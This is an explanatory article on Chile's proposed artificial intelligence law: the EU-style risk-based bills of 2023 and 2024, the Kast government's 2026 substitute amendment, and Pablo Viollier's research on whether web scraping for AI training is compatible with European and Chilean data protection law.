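# Pablo Viollier on Chile's artificial intelligence bills

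## Pablo Viollier and the bills before Chile's Congress

Pablo Viollier is a Chilean lawyer and researcher who works on data protection, cybersecurity and automated decisions. Chile's Congress has been debating a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. The text now before the Senate combines two bills. Members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, introduced the first in April 2023 (the 2023 motion), and President Gabriel Boric sent the second to Congress on 7 May 2024 (the 2024 government bill). Both took the European Union's AI Act as their model. The government of Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, wants a different kind of law and in December 2026 filed an amendment that would replace the whole text.

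### Viollier's career and writings

Viollier studied law at the Universidad de Chile and took an advanced master's degree in law and digital technologies at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Viollier has worked as a public policy analyst at Derechos Digitales, an NGO that defends human rights in digital settings, and as a regulatory lawyer at the telecommunications company VTR. Viollier was also head of cybersecurity at Santiago 2023, the corporation that organised that year's Pan American Games, and a senior consultant at the firm Data Compliance.

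Viollier's academic work, at the Universidad Central de Chile, is closer to the bills. He is a co-investigator in a project on the limits of automated decisions in public administration, which runs from 2023 to 2026 and is funded by Fondecyt, Chile's public fund for scientific research. The CV of another co-investigator, Coddou (2025), lists it as Fondecyt Regular project 1230895. A general AI law would cover many of the same decisions because public agencies use AI systems.

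Viollier's doctoral thesis, supervised by Pablo Contreras, has a title that translates as "Towards a framework of exceptions and limitations for data protection regulation that promotes the development of artificial intelligence". The title presents AI development as a goal of the exceptions but does not specify which exceptions Viollier would accept. Viollier Bonvin's *La compatibilidad del web scraping con los principios de la protección* (2025), published in a University of Seville journal, examines whether the automated copying of websites is compatible with European data protection law. It deals with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU AI Act, so its conclusions apply to Chile only by analogy.

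Searches under Viollier's name found no column, interview, article or congressional appearance on the Chilean bills. One may still be recorded in committee reports or newspaper archives.

### The European model

The EU AI Act is the best-known example of risk-based regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI increases. The same technique can therefore be heavily regulated in one setting and not at all in another. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, but the provider must first manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Lighter rules on openness require that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other software, such as a spam filter, gets almost no new duties. General-purpose models, which have no single use to classify,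 fall under separate rules.

Most of these duties apply before anyone has suffered harm. Supporters see that as the point of the law, because someone an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job may never find out why. But the duties also burden developers whose systems would have harmed nobody, and legislators have to guess in advance which uses are dangerous.

Whatever Chile's Congress decides, a Chilean company that sells an AI system in the EU must follow the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act there. Campusano Droguett and Giesen Espejo (2024), in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out the Act's effects outside the EU and expect it to influence other countries' laws. A similar Chilean law would spare companies selling there a second set of rules, but it would also put European duties on Chilean firms that never export.

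### Two bills become one

In Chile, a bill that members of Congress introduce is called a *moción*, and one that the President introduces is called a *mensaje*. The AI law comes from one of each.

The 2023 motion came first and drew on an EU regulation that was not yet law. The motion's preamble gives 2021 as the year the regulation was adopted, but the European Commission only proposed it that year, and the European Parliament did not approve it until March 2024. The deputies were working from a draft that European legislators later changed, including by adding the rules on general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, the motion would classify systems by risk, create a National AI Commission and set up authorisation procedures.

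The Chamber's committee on science and technology heard outside experts on the motion. One of them, Gonzalo Acuña, an engineer at the Universidad de Santiago de Chile with a French doctorate in automatic control, appeared on 27 September 2023. His slides, *Sesión Comisión Futuro, Ciencias, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (Acuña, 2023), cover the bill's general implications, analyse its text and suggest improvements.

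Boric's government decided to write its own bill. The bill's opening message, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), describes AI as a set of machine-based systems that infer outputs from inputs. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual spaces. The definition is nearly the same as the one in the EU AI Act. It is broad enough to cover both a music recommender and a system that helps decide a welfare claim, so the bill relies on risk categories to separate harmless systems from dangerous ones.

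The Ministry of Science presented the bill in those terms. Its announcement, carried in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), contrasted an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that suggests songs. The ministry proposed four levels of risk. A technical advisory council would help define them, and the future Data Protection Agency would impose penalties. To address the worry about innovation, the ministry added regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing systems) and measures for smaller companies.

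The day after the bill's introduction, the Chamber sent it to the Supreme Court. Chile's Constitution requires Congress to consult the court on bills that affect the organisation or powers of the judiciary. The court's response, the Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), is dated 21 June 2024.

Congress later merged the two bills, and the Chamber approved the result and passed it to the Senate. Published sources disagree on the date of the Chamber's vote and on whose bill it is. The merged bill carries the long title of the 2023 motion, which mentions robotics and "related technologies". But *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a study by the Universidad Católica's Centro de Políticas Públicas, describes the bill as having begun with a presidential message. In May 2026 the OECD's database still had a separate entry for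 the government's proposal, *Bill Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The Centro de Políticas Públicas UC study also argued that bills which Congress debates without reaching agreement cause harm, because they leave companies unsure of the rules and people without protection. It asked for a Chilean law that could work alongside those of other countries. These arguments support settling the matter and sharing some standards with other countries, but they do not by themselves require Chile to copy the European law.

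### The change of course in 2026

The government had changed by the time the Senate began serious work on the bill. On 30 August 2026, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that Kast's government would file a substitute amendment "in the coming days", proposing to replace the bill's entire text. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. The new text would draw on the examples of the United States and Singapore and aim to attract investment.

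Experts soon warned in the press that the hard part would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected, as Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), from 4 October, Minister Lincolao called the dilemma between innovation and safety "false" and said that a country which only observes is a "passenger". The amendment then in preparation would have no risk categories. But if innovation and safety do not conflict, that alone is no reason to drop the categories, and a defender of the 2024 government bill could also argue that the two are compatible. Dropping them needs a different justification, such as the cost of compliance or confidence that existing laws already deal with the harms.

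According to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (4 November 2026), the minister's draft also drew technical, legal and fiscal objections inside the government, from the finance ministry, the President's advisers and the ministry that manages the President's legislation. One objection concerned the effect on public revenue of offering technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation, which would let them deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years.

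Meanwhile, the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation waited for the amendment, which did not arrive. In November the committee unanimously approved the "idea of legislating" without it, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reported. The vote cleared the bill for the full Senate. The committee set 4 December as a preliminary deadline for amendments.

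The senators voted unanimously on the idea of legislating, which means they agreed only that there should be a law on the subject. Senators debate the articles after such a vote, and these senators knew that the government meant to replace the articles. The vote is therefore not evidence that they supported the European model.

The government filed its substitute amendment on the day of the deadline, more than three months after T13 reported that it was days away. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leaves penalties to other laws. Tax incentives, the subject of the November dispute, are among the matters left for Congress to debate.

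If the Senate accepts the new text, the bill goes back to the Chamber, which has already approved a version that follows the European model. If the Chamber rejects the Senate's changes, a committee of members from both houses has to look for a compromise. Opponents may also have grounds to challenge parts of the new text, because the Constitution requires amendments to relate directly to a bill's central ideas.

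## Risk categories, safeguards for rights and enforcement

Most of the 2024 government bill depends on risk categories and its own penalties, both of which Minister Lincolao's plans leave out. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia sent the bill to Congress with 31 articles, before it was merged with the 2023 motion. Those articles show how Boric's government meant the system to work.

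Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a Chilean retailer uses it to pick twenty people to interview out of two thousand. Under the bill, the software company is a "provider", the retailer is an "implementer", and both are "operators". State bodies can be either, so a ministry that hired staff this way would have the same duties as the retailer. A software company with no office in Chile would still have a provider's duties if someone used the program's output there.

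### Four levels of risk

The bill attaches different duties and fines to each of its four levels.

| Level | Uses it covers | What operators must do | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Seven listed kinds of system | Keep them off the market | 20,000 UTM |
| High | Uses with a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights | Meet seven sets of rules, from risk management to human oversight | 10,000 UTM |
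| Limited | Uses with a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with them | Try to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM |
| No evident risk | Everything else | Observe general principles such as non-discrimination | None |

The UTM is a Chilean unit of account that rises with inflation. At the rates printed with Olmos and Rivera's article of 7 December 2026, 20,000 UTM is about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.42 million.

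Whether a risk is "significant" under the bill depends on its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on its capacity to affect one or more people. The definition has no thresholds, so two careful lawyers could disagree about the same program, for instance about whether a small chance of grave harm outweighs a large chance of slight harm. Operators therefore need an official list of high-risk uses, which the bill leaves to the Ministry of Science.

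### The banned uses

The bill itself sets out the bans. It prohibits two kinds of manipulative systems, those that use imperceptible techniques to make people act in ways that damage their health and those that exploit someone's age, disability, personality or economic situation to cause harm. It also bans social scoring and the sorting of people by sensitive biometric traits when the sorting leads to harmful or discriminatory treatment. Systems may not infer emotions in policing, criminal proceedings, border control, workplaces or schools. The bill also bans face recognition databases built by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is the ban closest to Viollier's 2025 article on web scraping under European law.

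The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is loosely drafted. It extends to systems that "are harmful and/or affect" people's honour, integrity or sexual development, especially children's. The drafters were probably thinking of things like fake sexual images, but the "and/or" means the clause literally covers any harmful AI system, which would make the high-risk category pointless. A court would presumably read it more narrowly, though a company deciding whether to launch a product can't be sure of that.

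The widest exception is to the ban on real-time remote biometric identification, such as the use of cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The ban covers places open to the public, including privately owned ones like shopping centres. Police and prosecutors are exempt when they use such systems against threats to public security, or to prevent, investigate or punish crimes and *simples delitos*, a middle category of offences that includes ordinary theft.

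The EU AI Act also has an exception for the police, but a much narrower one. European police may use live identification only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in a serious crime, and they generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The Chilean exception applies only "in accordance with the law", so another statute could require a warrant, but the bill doesn't. The Chilean ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. In practice, it mostly restricts private companies and public bodies with no role in security, and does little to limit police surveillance.

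Most programs that rank job applicants would escape the bans. One that scored candidates' facial expressions in a video interview might not, because it would infer emotions in what is arguably a workplace. A rejected candidate could also argue that a personality test falls under the ban on social scoring, which covers systems that classify people by their "personal or personality characteristics" when the score leads to harmful treatment. The EU AI Act's ban is narrower because it also requires the harmful treatment to be unjustified or disproportionate, or to take place in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An employer could respond that the Chilean article is headed "generic" social scoring and so shouldn't cover a test for one job.

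### Who decides the category

A program that only screens CVs would probably count as high-risk, because a biased ranking can violate the right to equal treatment. But the 2024 articles don't mention recruitment. A new Technical Advisory Council on AI would propose a list of high-risk and limited-risk uses and update it at least every two years. The Ministry of Science would then finalize the list by regulation. According to Semanario Local, Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister at the time, said companies would then classify their own systems against the list, and the systems would not need certification before entering the market.

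The 2023 motion instead proposed a national commission and authorisation procedures. Prior authorisation could stop a biased program before it rejected anyone, but every company would have to wait for a decision, including those whose programs were not biased. Self-classification avoids the wait but depends on companies to read the list honestly. The 2024 government bill has no separate fine for choosing the wrong category, so the authority would have to prove both that the program belonged on the list and that it had broken the rules for high-risk systems.

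The council is less independent than its name suggests. Of its sixteen seats, including the chair, nine belong to ministries and other state bodies. The science minister appoints the other seven members for two years: three academics, two representatives of the technology industry and two of civil society. Members are not paid for attending. Nine members make a quorum, so the officials could meet and vote without the other members.

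Keeping the list out of the law makes sense because AI changes faster than Congress can legislate, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the ministry. If Congress passed the 2024 text now, Lincolao, who wants no risk categories, would decide which uses go in them. The ministry would have to follow the law's criteria, but the bill gives nobody else the power to add a use that the ministry left out.

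The law could also take effect before the ministry issues the regulation. It would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, while the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the regulation. If the government published the law in December, the bans would apply within weeks, but companies might wait most of a year to learn which systems were high-risk.

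### What the operator must do

If the list includes recruitment, the ranking program has to meet the seven sets of rules in Article 8. Someone must assess its risks repeatedly while it is in use, and manage its training data in a way that suits its purpose. The program needs technical documentation that shows it complies, and it must keep records of its operation. The retailer and the applicants must be able to understand reasonably well how it works. A trained person must be able to supervise it, and it has to be accurate, robust and secure. The regulation may set easier standards for smaller companies.

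The rule on human oversight requires systems to be designed so that people can supervise them, but the 2024 text doesn't oblige the retailer to have anyone review a particular rejection. A manager who approved every ranking without reading it might still comply. The bill also doesn't give applicants a right to have a person reconsider the decision, so they would have to look to data protection law for that.

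The bill also doesn't make clear who owes these duties. Article 8 assigns them to "high-risk AI systems", which can't have legal duties, and doesn't divide them between provider and implementer, whereas the EU AI Act has a separate list for each. The division matters here because only the software company can build record-keeping into the program, and only the retailer can assign a trained employee to watch it. The bill is clearer about duties after the sale. The retailer must monitor the program's performance, and if the program breaks the rules, the operator must immediately switch it off or withdraw it.

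A company unsure whether its program complies could test it first in a regulatory sandbox. Any state body may set one up in its own field, so the labour authorities could host a trial of recruitment software. Smaller companies get priority, as far as the budget allows. The company and the state body agree on a plan, and the state body can suspend the trial if a significant risk appears and the company fails to reduce it. A company that follows the plan in good faith is exempt from fines but still has to compensate anyone it harms. This seems a fair exchange for the company, but job applicants in a trial get less out of it because the bill does not require their consent.

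### Investigation and fines

The Data Protection Agency would enforce these rules. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia justified this choice by saying that every AI system uses data. That is true, but much of the harm the bill is meant to prevent has little to do with personal data. For example, an AI component that fails in an industrial machine is a safety problem, and privacy lawyers have no special knowledge of it.

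The Agency is a better fit for the job applicants' case. It could open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, demand information from the software company and the retailer, and summon their managers and staff to testify. The accused company would have fifteen working days to answer the charges, and the procedure could last no more than six months. The company could then challenge the decision in a Court of Appeals and then in the Supreme Court.

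If the Agency found that the ranking program broke the rules for high-risk systems, it could impose a fine of up to 10,000 UTM, or about US$708,000. The higher limit of 20,000 UTM applies only to banned systems. Within those limits, the Agency would set the fine according to how long the violation lasted, how many people it affected, the company's size and sales, and what the company did to repair the damage. The limits are the same for everyone, so a fine of US$708,000 could ruin a Chilean start-up but might not deter a multinational. Under the EU AI Act, a large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

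Some duties in the bill carry no fine. The bill lists three offences: running a banned system, breaking the Article 8 rules, and breaking the transparency rule for limited-risk systems. These don't cover the Article 10 duty to monitor a program after its sale or the Article 13 duty to tell people about serious incidents. Serious incidents include any violation of fundamental rights, so an operator that discovered its program had been marking down women would have 72 hours to notify those affected. An operator that kept quiet would be breaking the law without committing any of the listed offences. This looks like an oversight that Congress could easily fix.

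A harder problem is whether the Agency could cope with the work. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities*, compared Chile with Brazil and found that both face the same central dilemma of whether to extend a data protection authority's mandate or create a specialised agency. They expect Latin American countries to adopt broad European-style laws and then reshape them to fit local budgets and institutions. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Andrea Saffie, an officer of the association's Latin American forum, warned that extensive European-style duties "can strain regulators with limited resources". Saffie also worried that small companies might move their work into the informal sector.

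A separate AI agency wouldn't solve the resource problem, since it would need its own staff and budget. Expertise is the stronger argument for creating one. But the 2024 design already saves the authority a lot of work by not requiring it to approve systems in advance, so in that respect the design suits a small regulator better than the 2023 motion did.

### What a rejected applicant could do

An applicant who suspected the program was biased could complain to the Agency, but any fine would only punish the company, and the applicant would have to sue for compensation. Article 28 lets anyone harmed by the use of an AI system ask a civil court to stop the harmful conduct, award damages, order measures to prevent it from happening again and have the judgment published at the loser's expense. The case would follow a summary procedure, which is faster than an ordinary lawsuit.

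The message that accompanied the bill describes this as liability for fault, although the article doesn't mention fault. If the message is right, the applicant has to prove that the operator was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside someone else's software. The Agency can demand the program's records, but the bill doesn't give the applicant that right. The bill also doesn't provide for collective action, and suing alone may cost more than one missed interview is worth.

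The applicant would also have to decide whom to sue. "Operator" covers providers, implementers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, and the bill doesn't explain how they would share liability for damages. Diez Ringele (2024) critically analyses these liability rules in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, with who can be sued as one of the main subjects.

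### The text before the Senate in November 2026

The version the Senate committee voted on in November keeps the main structure and the 2024 ceiling on fines. According to CNN Chile, which cited the Senate's explanation, it has the same four levels of risk, bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation, and fines of up to 20,000 UTM.

Some details seem to have changed. In its explanation, the Senate mentions strict limits and greater duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order. If the articles themselves now list those fields, the ranking program's category would depend much less on the ministry. The Senate also calls the exceptions for live biometric identification "very qualified", which doesn't describe the 2024 exception. Either the Chamber narrowed the exception or the Senate overstated how limited it is. The Senate also refers to foreign companies "domiciled in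 Chile", whereas the 2024 text covered companies abroad whose systems produced output for use in Chile. If the Chamber removed that rule, a foreign software company could sell the ranking program to the retailer, and only the retailer would be responsible for it.

The Senate's explanation describes a body that would supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems, but it doesn't identify that body as the Data Protection Agency. It also doesn't mention the commission or the authorisation procedures from the 2023 motion. Their absence suggests the Chamber preferred the 2024 design, though a short explanation could easily omit them.

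### Two rival designs

Critics objected to the risk-based model well before Kast's government took office. The think tank Libertad y Desarrollo (2025) noted that the bill closely followed European law and departed sharply from self-regulation in the United States. It worried mainly that the bill could slow the development and use of AI in Chile. The effect on use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many Chilean businesses will buy AI systems rather than build them. A retailer that fears the paperwork may keep sorting CVs by hand, which leaves decisions subject to any prejudices its managers already have.

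In December 2025, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara proposed regulating AI sector by sector instead, without the general risk categories (Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, 2025). The advantage is that existing authorities know their fields. Labour inspectors understand hiring better than a data protection agency does, and financial regulators understand credit better. Each authority could write rules for the harms it sees, and nobody would have to compare the risks of a medical device and a recruitment program on a single scale.

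Regulating AI sector by sector would leave gaps, because some uses have no strong regulator and a general-purpose chatbot can give medical, legal and financial advice. Companies would also have to deal with several authorities that might define the same terms differently. This approach is hard to reconcile with the study's call for a law that works alongside those of other countries, since a Chilean company exporting to Europe would still have to classify its systems by risk. A short general law with common definitions could reduce the problem while leaving detailed duties to each sector.

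The government's substitute amendment also relies on other laws. But while the sectoral proposal is about who should write the rules, Lincolao mainly wants fewer obstacles to building and using AI. "We want to enable development, creation, testing and experimentation at all levels", the minister said in October, according to Cooperativa.

The amendment's filed text promises freedom from prior authorisation. This differs from the 2023 motion but not from the 2024 government bill, under which companies would have classified their own systems. For the retailer, the real change would be the loss of specific duties and fines for high-risk systems.

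Supporters of the amendment can reply that discrimination is already illegal. Chile's Labour Code prohibits it in employment, whether a manager or a program is responsible, so they can argue that a second set of penalties would add costs without prohibiting anything new. This argument is good where the victim can see the harm, but much weaker for the rejected applicant, who has no way to compare how the program treated two thousand people. The 2024 government bill requires documentation and records that an investigator could examine. Without a duty to keep them, the existing ban on discrimination may be very hard to enforce. Congress could compromise by dropping the four levels while still requiring records for decisions about jobs, credit or benefits.

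According to Olmos and Rivera, the amendment also focuses strongly on the state. This focus is the part of the amendment closest to Viollier's own research on automated decisions, although searches found no response from him to the amendment or to the sectoral proposal. Chile already has a national AI policy, in place since 2021, and a December 2023 circular on the responsible use of AI in the public sector, which offers guidance but doesn't create penalties. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, note that Peru passed a law first and postponed its strategy and ethical guidelines, while Chile did the reverse.

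## Personal data used to train AI systems

The 2024 government bill mostly regulates how companies design, sell and use AI systems. Viollier's article is about an earlier stage, the collection of data to train those systems. He argues that European legislators have tried to regulate algorithms but have made no similar effort to regulate the collection of training data. He asks whether data protection authorities can use their existing powers to reconcile web scraping with the GDPR, and concludes that legislators need to find a solution.

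The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep track of where their data came from, and providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. But these rules don't cover whether a developer may copy a particular website. For personal data, that depends on the GDPR, since the Act requires compliance with it, as Cippitani notes.

Suppose a developer uses a bot to copy two million public profiles from a professional networking site to train a language model. One profile belongs to an accountant who posted their name, work history and degrees in 2016 while looking for a job.

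### Why copying counts as processing

The GDPR applies to any "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting it, whether by automated means or not. Some developers reply that they collect personal data only incidentally, and that training turns text into numerical tokens that can't be used to recognise anyone. Hamburg's data protection commissioner partly supported them in 2024, arguing that language models don't process personal data because tokens are abstract, outputs are probabilistic and the risk of extracting someone's data is not significant.

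Viollier answers that this confuses different stages. Even if the developer later anonymises the accountant's profile, it first had to collect the original, and that step needs its own legal justification. This seems right, because Hamburg's argument is about what a trained model contains, which doesn't settle whether the developer could lawfully copy the profile. Viollier also cites audits that found personal and sensitive information in popular scraped datasets. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has rejected the "incidental" defence outright.

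Viollier concedes more than he needs to. He takes his definition of tokenisation from a dictionary, which describes replacing private data with a stand-in so that others can't see it, as payment companies do with card numbers. Tokenisation in a language model cuts text into short pieces and numbers them. Anyone with the list of pieces can turn the numbers back into text, so it doesn't hide the accountant's name.

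### Finding a lawful basis

The developer needs one of the GDPR's lawful bases for processing the data. To rely on consent, it would have to ask two million people with whom it has no relationship. The accountant could withdraw consent at any time, but that right is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the copying, and honouring a withdrawal might mean retraining the model.

That leaves legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. The developer must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the accountant's rights must not outweigh it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 4 October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify, rejecting the Dutch data protection authority's view. The case concerned a tennis association that had sold its members' data to sponsors. But the court also said the assessment must consider whether people could reasonably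 expect the processing when and where their data was collected.

Viollier thinks the hardest requirement for AI developers to meet is that people would reasonably expect their data to be used for training. Much of the information on the web is older than generative AI. An accountant with an online profile in 2016, for example, could hardly have foreseen that a language model would learn from it. The ICO adds that people don't come to expect a practice just because it is common in the industry.

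This argument is strongest for old data. Someone who posts a profile today has probably heard that AI companies copy the web, so a developer who used only recent profiles would have a better case. Even so, that person may not expect companies to copy this particular site, especially if its terms forbid scraping.

Viollier relies heavily on the ICO, which said in March 2024 that legitimate interest could work with suitable safeguards. By December, after a public consultation, the ICO was more cautious, having seen little evidence of measures that would deal with the risks of such "invisible" processing. Its views don't bind anyone in the EU, although British law still has largely the same rules as EU law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities and which Viollier also cites, accepted in December that legitimate interest could cover AI development,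 but it didn't give developers detailed guidance on when scraping would qualify.

Viollier shows that it is legally uncertain whether developers may train AI systems on personal data, but he doesn't show that it is illegal. He expects authorities to be more lenient with search engines and the Internet Archive than with companies that train models for private purposes. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that search engines could rely on legitimate interest, but gave people a right to have some results removed. A similar compromise is harder for language models, because a developer can't delete a person's data from a trained model as easily as Google can remove a link.

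### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

A lawful basis isn't enough by itself. The GDPR's principles are binding rules, and an authority can fine a company for breaking them.

Under purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose can generally reuse it only for compatible ones. The accountant published the profile to find work. Viollier accepts that training a model may sometimes be compatible with the original purpose. But the GDPR requires a case-by-case assessment, which nobody can do for data copied indiscriminately. The ICO also treats training a model and building a product on it as separate purposes, so the developer might pass the compatibility test for the language model but fail it for a recruitment tool based on that model.

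The developer can reasonably reply that it never changed the purpose, because it collected the profiles itself and always meant to train a model with them. Viollier reads purpose limitation as also binding third parties to whom data is transferred, but the networking site transferred nothing to the developer, which scraped the profiles itself. If a court accepted this reply, the principle would restrict scraping much less than Viollier thinks, and the case would depend mainly on the accountant's reasonable expectations.

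Data minimisation is a more serious obstacle. It requires developers to collect only the data they need, but they usually want as much as they can get. According to Viollier, even if a developer proved that it couldn't train the model without scraping, it would still have to show that it scraped as little personal data as possible. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has argued that a smaller and better-organised dataset can work just as well, but Viollier doubts this for large language models.

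In the profile case, though, the developer could do a lot to comply. A model can learn how accountants describe their work without learning their names, so the bot could skip names, photographs and contact details. An unusual career can still identify someone, and Viollier cites research by Li and colleagues that found even advanced tools can't remove all sensitive data. Still, minimisation is a clearer argument against careless scraping than against scraping in general.

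The other principles raise practical problems:

- **Accuracy:** The accountant may have changed jobs since 2016, and the developer has no relationship through which to learn of it. The model may also invent facts about the accountant.
- **Security:** This duty can fall on the networking site as well. In a joint statement in 2023, several countries' data protection authorities said that sites must protect even public data from unlawful scraping.
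- **Accountability:** The developer must be able to prove that it complies, which it can't do if it breaks the other principles.

Viollier doesn't analyse storage limitation, the principle that companies shouldn't keep identifiable data longer than necessary. This principle matters for AI training because developers often want to keep their datasets to train the next model.

### Solove and Hartzog's critique

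Viollier builds on the American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who argued in *The Great Scrape* (2024) that scraping violates nearly every key privacy principle. He considers their analysis to be about US law, so he sees his contribution as testing the claim against the GDPR. In his introduction, Viollier endorses the view that scraping conflicts with "each and every" principle, but in his conclusion he writes "most", which fits his evidence better.

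Solove and Hartzog describe scraping as the mass, unauthorised extraction of personal data for unspecified purposes and without limits. Such scraping conflicts with rules that require stated purposes and limits. Their critique is weaker against a developer who announces one purpose, copies one site and removes names before training. That developer would still struggle with transparency, because the accountant can't object to copying without being told about it. The GDPR normally requires a company that gets personal data indirectly to inform the people concerned within a month. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and sending two million notices might qualify.

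### Sandboxes and permits

The EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes exempt good-faith participants from fines under the Act, much as the Chilean bill's sandboxes would. If the data protection authority actively supervises the project and gives guidance, the exemption also covers fines under data protection law.

Viollier doubts that this is enough. He thinks the Act doesn't require the data protection authority to take part, but it says national authorities "shall ensure" its involvement when a system processes personal data, which sounds more like a duty. His stronger point is that a sandbox lasts for a limited period before the product reaches the market, while many models need regular retraining on new data. An exemption from fines also isn't a lawful basis for processing the data, and the accountant could still claim damages.

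Article 59 of the EU's AI Act, which Viollier doesn't analyse, lets developers in a regulatory sandbox reuse lawfully collected personal data to build AI systems that serve a substantial public interest, in fields such as health or energy. A general commercial language model would probably not qualify.

Viollier proposes an administrative permit for scraping rather than a ban, which he thinks would do serious social and economic harm. His evidence for this harm is thin, since he cites only Google's warning about a lawsuit over its own scraping. Under his proposal, a developer would apply to the data protection authority, which would examine the project and impose safeguards and compensation measures. In return, the developer would get legal certainty and could lawfully bypass websites' technical and contractual barriers to scraping.

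Viollier cites a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues that found a sharp rise in websites' use of these barriers. The barriers depend largely on voluntary compliance, so they keep out honest developers but not others. They also favour large internet companies that already have their own users' data. Viollier's permit would reward developers who accept supervision. He also wants it to give society a say in the kinds of AI that companies build, because he thinks data protection law has focused too narrowly on individuals.

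Viollier only sketches the proposal, leaving it for future research. It would need new legislation, since an authority can't currently license a company to ignore the GDPR's principles. The closest existing procedure is prior consultation, in which a company asks the authority for advice about high-risk processing. The permit would also override the wishes of website owners, who may have copyright or commercial reasons to refuse. And a privacy regulator would have to judge which AI projects serve the public, a political question on which it has no special expertise.

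### What Europe has done since

European courts and legislators have since moved towards accepting legitimate interest. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The ruling helps the developer in the example only a little, because Meta was using data from its own platforms and had told users how to object, while the accountant has never heard of the developer.

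In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people would have an unconditional right to object. The proposal addresses the uncertainty Viollier complains about. He wants an authority to decide on concrete projects, whereas the Commission would put a general rule in the law and leave developers to apply it first.

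### Chile's data protection law

Applying this argument to Chile is an extension that Viollier hasn't made himself.

If the accountant and the developer were both in Chile, the developer would currently be in a much better position. Law 19.628, from 1999, doesn't require consent for certain data from publicly accessible sources, including lists that show people's professions and degrees. It also lets companies use data from such sources for purposes other than the one they collected it for. A lawyer could dispute whether two million profiles are a "list", but the law is clearly far more permissive about public data than the GDPR is.

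Law 21.719, published on 13 December 2024 (Diario Oficial, *Regula la protección y el tratamiento de los datos personales*, 2024), will change this. According to Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026), it rewrites the 1999 law almost completely and follows the GDPR closely. Consent is the main lawful basis, and the alternatives include contracts, legal obligations and legitimate interests that don't harm the person's rights. Fines can reach 20,000 UTM, according to a leaflet from Chile's cybersecurity agency, ANCI, *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025). The 2024 government bill sets the same maximum.

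The new law also applies to data from publicly accessible sources, so most of Viollier's reasoning about legitimate interest would carry over. But the law lets people object to the processing of data from a public source when no other legal ground for it exists. A developer could argue that this makes public availability a legal ground until someone objects. Opponents could reply that the law lists its lawful bases elsewhere, and that a right to object doesn't add another. The opponents' reading fits the law's overall design better, but the wording gives developers an argument they don't have under the GDPR.

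Law 21.719 also gives people a right, once a system is in use, not to be subject to automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, express consent and cases set out in law. Even when an exception applies, the company must provide an explanation, human involvement and a way to have the decision reviewed. The law would therefore give a job applicant rejected by a program the human review that the 2024 government bill doesn't offer.

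None of this applies yet. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in November Congress voted to postpone it until 15 October 2027, partly because the Data Protection Agency isn't yet operating (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). In May, the Senate had rejected the nominees for the Agency's council. The government now expects the Agency to set criteria for applying the law before October 2027 (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). Those criteria would be an obvious place to deal with scraping.

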